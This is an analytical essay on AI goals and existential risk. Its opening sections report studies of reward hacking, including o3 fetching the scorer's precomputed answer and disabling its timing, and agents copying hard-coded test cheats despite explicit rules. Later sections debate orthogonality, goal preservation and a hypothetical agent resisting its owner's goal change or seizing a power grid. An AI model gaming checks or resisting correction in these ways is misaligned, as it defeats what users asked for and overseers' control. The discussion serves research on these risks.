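METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, saw several models exploit flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task. In one example from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. A scoring program timed o3's program and compared its output with the correct answer. o3's program searched the running software for the answer that the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and disabled a step the scorer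 needed for accurate timing. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" each time.

METR contrasts this with an older system that exploited the scoring of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. That system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it couldn't have known that it was cheating. A lack of understanding can't explain every exploit by o3. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted.

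The ten answers show that o3 could recognise the exploit when asked, but not that it had considered the question while planning, just as a model that finds errors on request may not look for them in its own work. METR's experiments with different instructions are more informative. METR added one of four instructions to another task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the task was presented as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

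A user who instructs a model not to cheat tells it what they want before it chooses a plan. METR suggests that models may nevertheless treat its tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, and notes that the version about real research was somewhat contrived. The behaviour also varied widely between tasks. An early version of o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7 per cent of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set.

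These results count against Loosemore's fourth step, at least for small-scale misbehaviour. In the clearest case, o3 produced a plan and judged that it was not what the user intended, yet remained a capable programmer. Loosemore could reply that o3 was far from able to overpower humanity, and that such conflicts might keep a system from becoming that capable. There is some evidence that greater ability doesn't remove the problem by itself. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that more capable models generally cheated more on a set of programming tasks that no honest solution can pass.

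METR's explanation is that training rewards high scores, and exploiting the scoring is an effective way to get them. Developers could still use a model's ability to recognise an exploit by having it flag another model's cheating, which they would then penalise. This resembles what Loosemore calls "checking code", a part of the system that compares plans with what the programmers say they intended. But METR warns that the penalty may also teach the penalised model to cheat in ways the checker can't detect.

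### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School reported 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid counted each working session of a model as an agent, and counted it again in each round. About 80 per cent of the agents were sessions of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. For example, the program might have to add two numbers, but the test required 2 + 3 to give 6. An honest agent could submit working code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent might add a line that returned 6 whenever the inputs were 2 and 3, which the instructions explicitly forbade.

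When gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, it cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

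Vaid does not report asking the agents whether they thought the cheat was intended, so the evidence about this is only indirect. In their written reasoning, agents often said they copied the cheat because it had been accepted. Vaid also trained a probe, which reads information from a model's internal activity, to detect the statement that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was permitted), agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, but the margins of error overlap. These scores come from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, and permission to cheat isn't the same as a view about what the task's author intended.

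If the agents took acceptance as permission, they believed the cheat was allowed and were not knowingly doing what they thought people didn't want. That belief was wrong, because an automatic test had marked the cheat as accepted and the written rule still applied. Vaid also considers that the cheat may have just shown the agents working code that passed, which would help explain why most of them also copied a cheat marked as rejected.

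The experiment with an AI reviewer gives better evidence of what the model could recognise. Vaid had gpt-5.6-luna decide whether to accept each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other sessions of the same model then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 also cheated. The model could evidently reject a cheat as a reviewer and still write one as a worker. But a reviewer that rejected everything would also have caught every cheat, so the result would be more convincing with a figure for how much honest code the model accepted.

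When the record had no labels, a chat warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. Every agent already had the rule in its instructions, so the warning may have worked partly by drawing attention to it. But when the cheat was marked as accepted, 82 per cent of the agents still cheated after a warning that named both the faulty test and the rule. Inattention is a poor explanation for that. Either the agents gave the acceptance more weight than the rule, or the rule had little influence on what they did.

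Agents can also react differently to the same exploit. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One found that it could make an unproved conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in a theorem, and saved this in its notes as a breakthrough. The trick spread through a shared library of accepted proofs, but some agents reported the cheating instead of joining in.

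### Why these cases do not reveal a fixed goal

A model that cheats after recognising an exploit does not necessarily have a high score as its final goal, as the agent that forges the customers' forms does. Training may have made exploiting tests a habit without giving the model any goal of scoring well. METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations, and treats the cheating there as something they learned in training. A model might also be responding to several things at once, such as the user's instructions, the tests and what its teammates have done.

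The same version of gpt-5.6-luna, with the same rule in its instructions, cheated in 4 per cent of cases or 94 per cent depending on what was in the record. The agents could have had the same goal throughout if the record changed their beliefs about how to achieve it. In another experiment, Vaid gave single agents an empty record and told them only that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted, and 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and were not told this. The 30 had no cheat to copy, so the model could often invent one itself. Agents may have read the statement about acceptance as permission, or they may have wanted acceptance and learned from the statement how to get it.

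Other results are harder to explain if the agents wanted only acceptance. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Most agents still copied the cheat, although the penalty gave an agent that wanted only acceptance good reason to avoid it. They may have expected to pass the automatic test anyway.

The tendency to cheat didn't always last, either. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap almost disappeared (39 against 32 per cent). Much of the effect of seeing the cheat therefore depended on what was in the conversation. That doesn't look like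 a paperclip maximizer's lasting commitment to one goal, although a model could have a lasting goal and still need the conversation to work out how to pursue it.

An experiment could separate some of these explanations by changing what acceptance requires. The agents would see the same record of accepted cheats, but learn that from now on reporting the faulty test will be accepted and cheating will be rejected. Agents that want acceptance should then report the test, whereas agents that merely copy their teammates should keep cheating.

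## Whether an agent that judges reasons would revise its goal

An agent can drop a plan without giving up its final goal, because the plan serves that goal badly or because the agent learns that its owner meant something else. Müller and Cannon think that an AI broad enough to escape human control would also be able to question its final goal. Häggström agrees that it could, but expects it to keep the goal in nearly every case.

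### Two meanings of "intelligence" in one argument

Müller and Cannon set out the usual argument for existential risk, here the risk of human extinction, as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk.

They accept both premises but think that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first premise is about general intelligence, because it describes a mind like ours but with more of every ability. They think the second, the orthogonality thesis, holds only for instrumental intelligence. The argument is then invalid, in the same way as "banks hold money and rivers have banks, so rivers hold money."

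They also consider using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, they doubt the second premise, because people can reflect on their goals and a mind that far exceeds ours should be able to as well. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt that an instrumentally intelligent system would escape control. Programs already play Go far better than any person, and none has begun to pursue goals outside the game. Treating skill at finding means as one part of general intelligence doesn't help the argument either, since the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for that part.

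Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general to show what the narrower kind of intelligence lacks. Only the general has to move between "frames", their word for ways of seeing what the problem is. An adult playing chess with a small child does this when she decides that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and lets the child win. Omohundro's chess robot also leaves its frame when it works out that it can't play while it is switched off. They ask why a machine that can widen its frame that far would not go on to consider whether chess matters.

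However, the general gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war, and the adult gives up the game because she already cares about the child. Each gives up a lesser goal for one she cares about more. Neither example shows someone giving up the goal they care about most, which is what the paperclip maximizer would have to do.

### What the Go player can think

Müller and Cannon call the line that the usual picture draws between what an agent can and can't think arbitrary. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. On the usual picture, it can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and of killing all humans to improve its chances of winning. But it can't think that some things matter more than winning at Go, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them.

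Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent can have. Müller and Cannon treat it as a thesis about which thoughts a machine can have when they write that it denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. On that reading, it would be arbitrary. The thought about stabbing combines a fact, that stabbing hurts people, with a recommendation to stop. A Go player that deals with people would need to know the fact, if only to predict how they would react, but it could know this and still not treat the pain as a reason to stop.

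Häggström makes a similar point by distinguishing the ability to consider a proposition from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider anything a person can, including the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. But if "utility" means the number of games the machine wins, and that number stays the same, the claim is false, and the machine would reject it because it reasons well.

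Someone could object that Häggström gets this result by defining "negative utility" in terms of the machine's own goal. He considers defining it instead as more violations of the Ten Commandments, or as a lower balance of pleasure over suffering in the world. The machine could then conclude that the claim is true, but it would have no reason to act on it, because its goal is to win at Go.

### Four ways to keep a goal

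Müller and Cannon's four ways in which an intelligent agent might keep a bad goal get different answers from Häggström:

- It is unable to reflect on the goal. He rules this out, since a superintelligence can by definition do any kind of thinking that people can.
- It is able to reflect but doesn't. He thinks this is open. People seem to benefit from sometimes looking at their lives from outside, and a machine might too, but how often it did so could depend on its design.
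- It reflects but doesn't revise the goal. This is what he expects, apart from a few special situations.
- It revises the goal but doesn't act on the new one. He rules this out as well, because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

Müller and Cannon say that all four conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. That fact shows that a general intelligence can do these things, but not that every general intelligence would. Häggström suggests that our flexibility comes from confusion. People often don't know what they ultimately want, so they try one aim after another until something suits them. A machine that knew exactly what it wanted would not need to do this.

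Human reflection may also depend on having many goals. Müller and Cannon observe that we often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another and we must decide which matters more. A doctor who values both honesty and kindness can weigh one against the other. A machine with a single final goal would have no other final goal to weigh against it, however intelligent it was. If people reflect for this reason, their example is reassuring only about machines with several final goals.

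### Why a maximizer would keep its goal

Häggström's case for the third option rests on goal preservation, the idea that keeping a final goal intact is itself a useful means to it. To decide whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips, the maximizer needs a standard of comparison. Until it has changed its goal, its standard is paperclips. Suppose it expects to make 1 million clips a year for ten years, but would make no more after this year if it changed its goal:

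keep the goal: 10 million clips

switch to protecting ecosystems: 1 million clips

So the maximizer keeps its goal. In some cases, though, switching would lead to more paperclips. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the maximizer and can read its goal. The captor threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer obeys, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximizer obeys because that leads to more paperclips.

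This agent has given up its final goal only because paperclips were all it cared about when it decided, not because it judged that ecosystems are worth more. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström discuss other cases of this kind in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). Häggström notes that the threat doesn't seem to work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial account of rational choice that its supporters developed partly to make agents immune to blackmail.

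The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't move beyond its interest in paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier".

Häggström later admits that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending. Anyone can redescribe any change of goal in this way, so no behaviour could count against the claim that final goals are stable. The redescription also doesn't help developers work out whether training would produce a machine that simply pursues paperclips or one that pursues them until it finds something worthier.

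### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler make a different argument against goal preservation. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (July 2025), they argue that an agent never violates instrumental rationality by abandoning a goal. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for reasons). Arguments for instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality.

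Suppose the workshop agent has a button that would replace its goal of making clips with the goal of growing trees. On Monday it does everything that making clips requires, and in the evening it presses the button. On Tuesday it makes no clips, but by then it no longer has the goal of making them, so it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has. Southan and his co-authors conclude that the agent is not instrumentally irrational at any time.

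One reply is that the agent makes its mistake on Monday evening, when it still wants there to be clips on Tuesday and knows there will be none unless it keeps its goal. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to something it wants at that moment. If the timing argument is right, though, the agent isn't required to take this means, because the clips go unmade only after it has stopped wanting them.

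Part of the disagreement is about what instrumental rationality demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes it as adopting suitable means to one's ends. On a "wide-scope" reading, it only forbids certain combinations of attitudes, such as a student intending to pass an exam and believing that she must study to pass, but not intending to study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, an agent can resolve such a conflict in three ways. The student could decide to study, give up on the exam, or stop believing that studying is necessary. The last seems less rational than the others, which is one objection to the wide-scope reading. But if giving up on the exam is acceptable, instrumental rationality doesn't always require people to keep their ends.

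The usual paperclip maximizer answers to a more demanding standard. It picks whatever has the highest expected utility, and its utility counts clips whenever they are made. Compare it with two other agents that face the same choice. Each can keep its goal and make 1 million clips a year for ten years, or switch after the first year and grow 1 million trees a year instead:

| What the agent counts | Keep the goal | Switch after a year | Best choice |
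|---|---|---|---|
| Clips made in any year | 10 million | 1 million | Keep |
| Clips made this year | 1 million | 1 million | Either |
| Whatever it wants at the time, one point per item | 10 million | 10 million | Either |

The agent in the first row has a clear reason not to switch, because it would lose 9 million clips. The agent in the second row is too short-sighted to care. The third would gladly switch to wanting something even easier to get, such as pebbles on a beach. The timing argument doesn't make the first agent more likely to switch. Its lasting preference for clips stops it from switching, whether or not philosophers say that rationality requires it to keep that preference.

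Southan has said that the paper has "a narrow target", the attempt to derive goal preservation from instrumental convergence. He finds it plausible that AI systems will, for other reasons, have preferences that lead them to preserve their goals. The convergence thesis is supposed to apply to almost any intelligent agent, however alien. But if goal preservation depends on a particular way of valuing the future, its defenders have to show that real systems will value the future that way.

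### What an agent will probably do

We can't infer whether an agent will drop its goal just from whether rationality permits it. An agent may be free to drop its goal and never do so, as people are free to move to another country but mostly stay where they are. An agent may also drop its goal when doing so is irrational, because of a fault or further training.

Gallow found a bias towards keeping existing desires, which supports Bostrom's expectation but does not show that every rational agent must keep its goal. Predicting what a particular machine would do requires more information about its desires and the choices it faces.

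*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that when an agent has more than one goal, self-preservation may help with one of them without helping with the goals taken together. The same applies to preserving a goal. Suppose the workshop agent values each clip at 1 point and letting its owner change its goals at 12 million points. She now wants to replace the goal of making clips. Resisting her would save 9 million clips, worth 9 million points, but lose the agent 12 million points, so it should let her go ahead. If it valued her control at only 5 million points, it should resist. Predicting whether it will resist therefore requires knowing how much it values each goal.

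None of this shows that a machine would drop a goal because the goal is bad. An agent that can easily abandon its goals could abandon a good one as easily as a bad one. The strongest version of the link between competence and judgement would require the agent to be sensitive to whether a goal is worth having, which Southan and his co-authors call ends-rationality.

### Whether moral learning comes with other learning

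An agent might acquire that sensitivity through learning. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. If so, responsiveness to ethics could be a feature of very capable AI that is "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". He draws partly on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so his suggestion is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as stated. It would still undermine much of the worry, because machines would tend to acquire moral abilities along with their other abilities.

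The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), replies that moral understanding need not bring moral motivation. A superintelligence might give better answers than anyone about what it ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about acting on them. If it wants only paperclips, it normally has no instrumental reason to change that goal to fit its moral conclusions. Dung thinks an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to show that an agent can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals.

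This reply depends on what Railton means by "responsive". To bargain with engineers, the workshop agent might have to learn which offers they regard as unfair. If being responsive requires only that, the agent could predict resentment and use the predictions to exploit people, which would fit Dung's point that an agent can understand morality without being moved by it. But Railton's hypothesis could also be that an agent learns to notice such things reliably only if it gives them some weight in their own right. That would be the kind of dependence Dung asks for. The evidence from psychopaths doesn't establish it, since whatever makes them indifferent to others might separately cause their cognitive deficits. And a dependence in human brains might not hold in a machine that learns differently.

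Dung offers some evidence from reinforcement learning. Developers can train a system to excel at maximizing more or less any reward, even a pointless one such as a video-game score collected by moving in circles. A system's goal and its skill at pursuing it therefore seem to vary independently. Dung leaves open whether this would still hold for a system that can solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only some kinds of reward can produce such broad ability, then having that ability places some limits on a system's goals. It is also unclear what final goal, if any, a system has when developers train it in other ways.

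Dung also has to explain why people revise their final goals if superintelligences wouldn't. He suggests that our true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for this view because they refuse food for a cause. Dung could say that they still have the drive and that something else outweighs it. But then people have final goals besides their basic drives, and it is less clear that those are fixed. He also suggests that intelligence and final goals may be independent in machines but not in people.

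### From moral judgement to motive

Häggström grants that three views in metaethics, the branch of philosophy about the nature of morality, would together defeat most of his argument:

- Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths.
- Moral cognitivism, by which he means that any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what those truths are.
- Moral internalism, in a version on which an agent that knows the moral truth must act on it.

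He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks it makes catastrophe less likely but still possible.

Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, for how specialists in metaethics see two of these views:

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards the opposite |
|---|---|---|
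| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% |

If the same people answered both questions, between about 7 and 41 per cent of them favour both views. The figures don't show where in that range the true share lies, though Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. The survey had no question about whether moral truths are knowable, but Dung says scepticism about this plays only a minor role in current debates.

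Many internalists hold a weaker view than the one Häggström describes. They usually claim that sincerely judging that one ought to do something brings some motivation, or some reason, to do it. But an agent can have a reason without being moved by it, and a motive can be too weak to change what the agent does. In the earlier example, seizing the power grid was expected to yield 9 million clips and buying electricity 4 million. If the agent's moral judgement gave it a motive against seizing the grid equivalent to 3 million clips, it would still seize the grid. Some internalists also say that the link between judgement and motivation holds only for people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither in the relevant sense.

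Even strong internalism, the view that sincere moral judgement always motivates, allows for a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Dung asks what a strong internalist would say about amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory, as a professor of ethics might, but feel no inclination to act on it. Strong internalists don't deny that such people can exist. They say that an amoralist who declares "I ought to keep my promise" isn't sincerely making a moral judgement, and is perhaps only reporting what other people call right. They would say the same of the machine's declaration that killing is wrong.

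An internalist could answer that such a machine lacks some moral knowledge and so isn't superior to humans in every domain, which may be a good reason not to call it superintelligent. But it could still run factories, predict what people will do and seize a power grid. To show from internalism that such a machine would be safe, one has to show that an agent with those abilities would also make sincere moral judgements, and that the resulting motives would be strong enough to outweigh its other motives.

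Müller and Cannon say that anyone who relies on the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation needs to defend it. They also ask whether a superintelligent AI "without motivation" would be an existential risk at all. However, the paperclip maximizer has one very strong motive, though no moral ones.

They also consider whether a defender of the orthogonality thesis could say that any goal is as good as any other, which would leave a machine nothing to discover by reflecting. They complain that nobody has stated or justified this assumption. Häggström calls it a straw man, since he doubts moral realism and still argues about ethics almost daily. A defender doesn't need the assumption, because someone can believe that paperclips are objectively worthless and also that a machine could know this and still make them.

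### Minds that choose their own goals

The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, goes further than Müller and Cannon and says that a mind unable to criticise its goals isn't a general intelligence. He argues that chess programs have improved since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 by limiting their search more and more to moves likely to win. An artificial general intelligence could learn to win at chess, but could also choose not to, pick the most interesting move instead, or invent a new game. Deutsch writes that "objectives are ideas like any others", which a thinking mind creates, criticises and improves. He has since said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

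This is partly a matter of definition. Deutsch can reserve "general intelligence" for minds that question their goals, but if a system can design factories, write proofs and persuade engineers without ever questioning whether paperclips matter, calling it something else doesn't change what it can do. Müller and Cannon's argument has the same weakness wherever it relies on defining general intelligence to include reflection on goals. They would still have to show that a system without such reflection couldn't escape control.

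Deutsch also makes a claim that doesn't depend on definitions. He says that the more a person's creativity is forced into "a monomaniacal channel", the worse that person copes with unforeseen difficulties. As evidence, he points to prehistory, when people could think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost no progress. He attributes this stasis to cultures that trained everyone to conform, and contrasts it with the prospect of the planet being turned into paperclips. If his claim applied to machines, a paperclip maximizer would fail before it got very far.

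It is hard to know what went on in prehistoric minds, and slow progress may have had other causes. The comparison is also imperfect, because the cultures Deutsch describes discouraged new ideas of every kind, including better ways to do familiar things. A maximizer's goal would be narrow, but it would welcome any new idea that led to more paperclips.

Recent AI systems are evidence against Deutsch's related claim that anyone who wants to create a general intelligence will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. DeepSeek trained its proof-writing model towards such an objective, and the model then solved most of the problems from a mathematical olympiad. Deutsch could reply that mathematicians had already chosen those problems and decided what would count as a solution. An agent that has to run an enterprise for years would meet difficulties that nobody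 had defined in advance, and competition results are weak evidence of how well it would handle them.

Deutsch says that minds free to choose their goals could be dangerous in the way humans are, and he expects some of them to be criminals. His remedy is to give such minds full rights and membership of an open society.

### Where criticism of a goal would lead

*First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* replies to critical rationalists, who share Deutsch's view that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism. It accepts that an advanced AI's goals would be ideas in its mind and would change, but argues that an agent can criticise a goal only by the standard of other goals it already has.

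Its example is a student who plans to become a doctor. He might ask whether he would be happier as a programmer, whether he could save more lives by working in finance and donating some of his salary, or whether he only wants to please his parents. Each question challenges his plan by appealing to something he cares about. Suppose someone tells him to spend his life painting things orange instead, because the world would then contain more orange things. The reasoning is valid, but it doesn't move him because he doesn't care how many orange things there are. A paperclip maximizer might also be unmoved by arguments about the value of ecosystems.

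The student could also criticise the goals he used as standards, such as making money, but he would need other goals to do so. The document concludes that an agent's current goals always trace back to "seed goals" that it was born or built with, even if it has since abandoned some of them. This claim is about goals that change through argument. People also come to care about new things without any argument, as when someone has a child or learns to love a sport that used to frighten them. A machine's goals might change this way too, but there is no reason to expect such changes to favour goals worth having.

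Deutsch's side therefore has to show that criticism improves goals from almost any starting point, not only that intelligent agents revise their goals. The other side has to show that some dangerous starting points are stable. The example of a student whom a valid argument fails to persuade about the colour orange doesn't show this for machines.

Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that the positions can be compared by treating an agent's goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point can come to rest almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is right, it always ends at the goal that objective morality prescribes. There could also be a limited number of resting places, and developers would then have to find out which ones are good and start the machine close enough to one of those. It is also possible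 that the goal would never settle.

Even if revision always led agents to the same goal, that goal might not be safe for people. Häggström notes that if the objectively true morality were to maximize pleasure, a machine that followed it would have reason to rebuild everything, including human bodies, into whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. For designers who could still choose a machine's values in that situation, Bostrom has proposed a compromise in which the machine would convert almost all of the accessible universe but set aside the Milky Way for people and other animals.
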